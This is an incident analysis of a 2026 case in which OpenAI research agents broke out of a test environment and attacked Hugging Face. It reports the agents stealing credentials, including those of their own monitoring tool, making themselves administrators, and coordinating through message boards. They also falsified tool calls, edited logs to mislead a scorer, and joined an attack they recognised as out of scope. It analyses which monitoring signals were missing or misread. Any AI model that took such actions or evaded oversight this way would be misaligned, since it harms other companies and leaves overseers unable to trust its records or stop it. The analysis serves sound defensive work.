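Hugging Face announced the intrusion on Thursday 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to triage its security alerts, and it detected the compromise by correlating several alerts. The announcement dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, the attackers had been inside for about two days by then.

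The company then changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend had slowed its response, though the company doesn't say so. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends.

Hugging Face fixed the two weaknesses the attackers had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and replaced the credentials the attackers had touched. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. It used AI agents to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days.

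Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked real attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident, which seems sensible for any organisation that expects to analyse such logs.

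### The alert of 19 July

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet suspect its own agents.

OpenAI's response began with an alert at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, after a monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related API calls involving the package server's roles. The calls came from agents in a new test run, based on a different model, and were unrelated to Hugging Face. These agents had found key material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators. The key material still worked even though the earlier agents' runs had ended.

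Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime the agents had moved on:

| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine beneath their container |
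| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs |

Under OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, the runs would probably have stopped before the agents read the secrets.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and initially denied outbound network access to all workloads in that research environment. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every workload that used the main model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running, so it evidently hadn't had a complete list of where those models were running.

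The connection to Hugging Face emerged when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems. It had also come across the outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server while investigating. The programmer Simon Willison, who pieced together a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk, highlights this exchange.

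### How many agents took part

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which had described the intruder as a single autonomous agent system. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

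The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One that called itself PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed parts of those assignments on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. No token recorded this delegation, so an investigator could reconstruct the chain only by reading the messages.

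The agents' behaviour was therefore highly correlated, and a filter that excuses whatever many similar callers do would have excused this too.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it checked their logs and rejected answers they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't built such a check. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents came to cheat on the test by finding its solutions, which became the common explanation and is quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). But the agents had worked out how to produce a valid answer to any task within hours of finding one another.

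Because of this worry, the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report, at least 96 transcripts, or more than 7%, contain a falsified tool call, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All of these were small tests that were easy to notice. Agents also edited some logs they could reach, but the transcripts didn't come from those logs. This is direct evidence for keeping the authoritative log beyond an agent's control.

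The review has several limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from what they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or verify OpenAI's own report. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. The counts of 1,200 and 700 are good approximations, but some activity took place on other message boards that the data don't fully cover.

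Forlini (2026) also notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't check how clearly the prompt set the limits of the task. The agents' written reasoning shows that at least some of them recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway.

### Signals that were absent

Nobody can rerun the incident with different controls, so any view of what would have shortened it is a judgement. It helps to separate cases where staff had no signal from cases where they had one but misread it or didn't connect it with others.

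OpenAI's report mentions no alert between the 7 July restart and 19 July. During those twelve days, agents reached the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and broke into another company. OpenAI did monitor the written reasoning of some models, but had focused this monitoring on agents its staff used for programming rather than research tests.

The easiest remedy would probably have been an alert for any new administrator account that no staff member had requested. It would rarely give a false alarm, and it could have fired on the evening of 26 June, more than two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

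Narrower permissions might not have stopped agents from posting on the message board, because Wijk and colleagues found that they could do so with only the permissions needed to install software. A separate package server for each run would have removed the shared space. If that was too expensive, an identity for each run would at least have let a detector count the new folders each agent created and notice if one created hundreds while installing only ten packages, which it would have no reason to do.

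Hugging Face also lacked a signal. The 14 credentials were in a public dataset on its site. If it had searched public datasets for its own tokens and revoked any it found, the agents would have lost these 14. This might only have delayed them, because other agents had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May.

### Signals that staff misjudged

On 27 June the detector flagged the port sweep. The responders found the right test and even the message board, but they let the run continue.

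The test was meant to show whether agents could hack, so an alert about hacking looked like an expected result, which helps explain the decision. Reviewers needed to know whether the agents were attacking their assigned program or something else. A written list of the systems that agents may touch in each test would have made that clear. The package server was not the target, so any attack on it would have been a reason to stop.

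Stopping the run would also have given the responders time to look for further damage. If they had listed the server's administrators, they would have seen two accounts created the night before, and OpenAI might have discovered the compromise eight days sooner.

But a pause alone would probably not have been enough, because OpenAI stopped everything on 5 July and the agents escaped again within about a day of the restart. Staff had treated the problem as a faulty server, so they repaired it and gave it back to agents that had learned to misuse it. A staged restart, with an alert for every attempt to reach an outside address, would have tested the repair better. Of the measures considered here, this one seems the most likely to have protected Hugging Face.

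### Signals that nobody connected

By 5 July, people at OpenAI had between them seen most of the pattern, but no one person had. One team had observed the message board and internet access in late May, and the responders of 27 June had rediscovered the board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know in early July that the board existed or realise how significant the agents' communication was.

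A shared incident record would have been a simple remedy. If each team had filed its observations under the package server's name, anyone who opened the 5 July incident would have found two earlier reports of agents communicating through the same server. The incident would then have looked like a recurring problem with the agents, and the restart two days later would have been harder to justify.

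The two companies could also have made the connection sooner. They were in contact on 17 July, but about whether OpenAI was a victim. Hugging Face later reported that its evidence included the name of OpenAI's server, though neither company says when Hugging Face found it. If they had exchanged lists of suspicious addresses and accounts on the 17th, OpenAI might have stopped its tests two days before the events of 19 July. That would not have prevented the theft from Hugging Face, which had ended on the 13th.

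### OpenAI's claim about its present monitoring

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It claims that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have detected the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have come by the early hours of 10 July.

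This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But it is a company's retrospective claim about its own product, and nobody independent has checked it. OpenAI says that hindsight helped it improve its reviews at finding this type of behaviour, so success on the same incident is to be expected and is weak evidence that the reviews would catch a new one.

The claim also leaves out the false positive rate. OpenAI runs a vast number of tests, and agents look for shortcuts in many of them, so the monitor might page staff far too often. A more convincing evaluation of the monitor would use unfamiliar incidents and count how often it pages staff in an ordinary week.

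Paging staff in time would have helped only if they had then made the right decision. The staff who received the alert on 27 June had two weeks to act, but they lacked a reason to stop the run.
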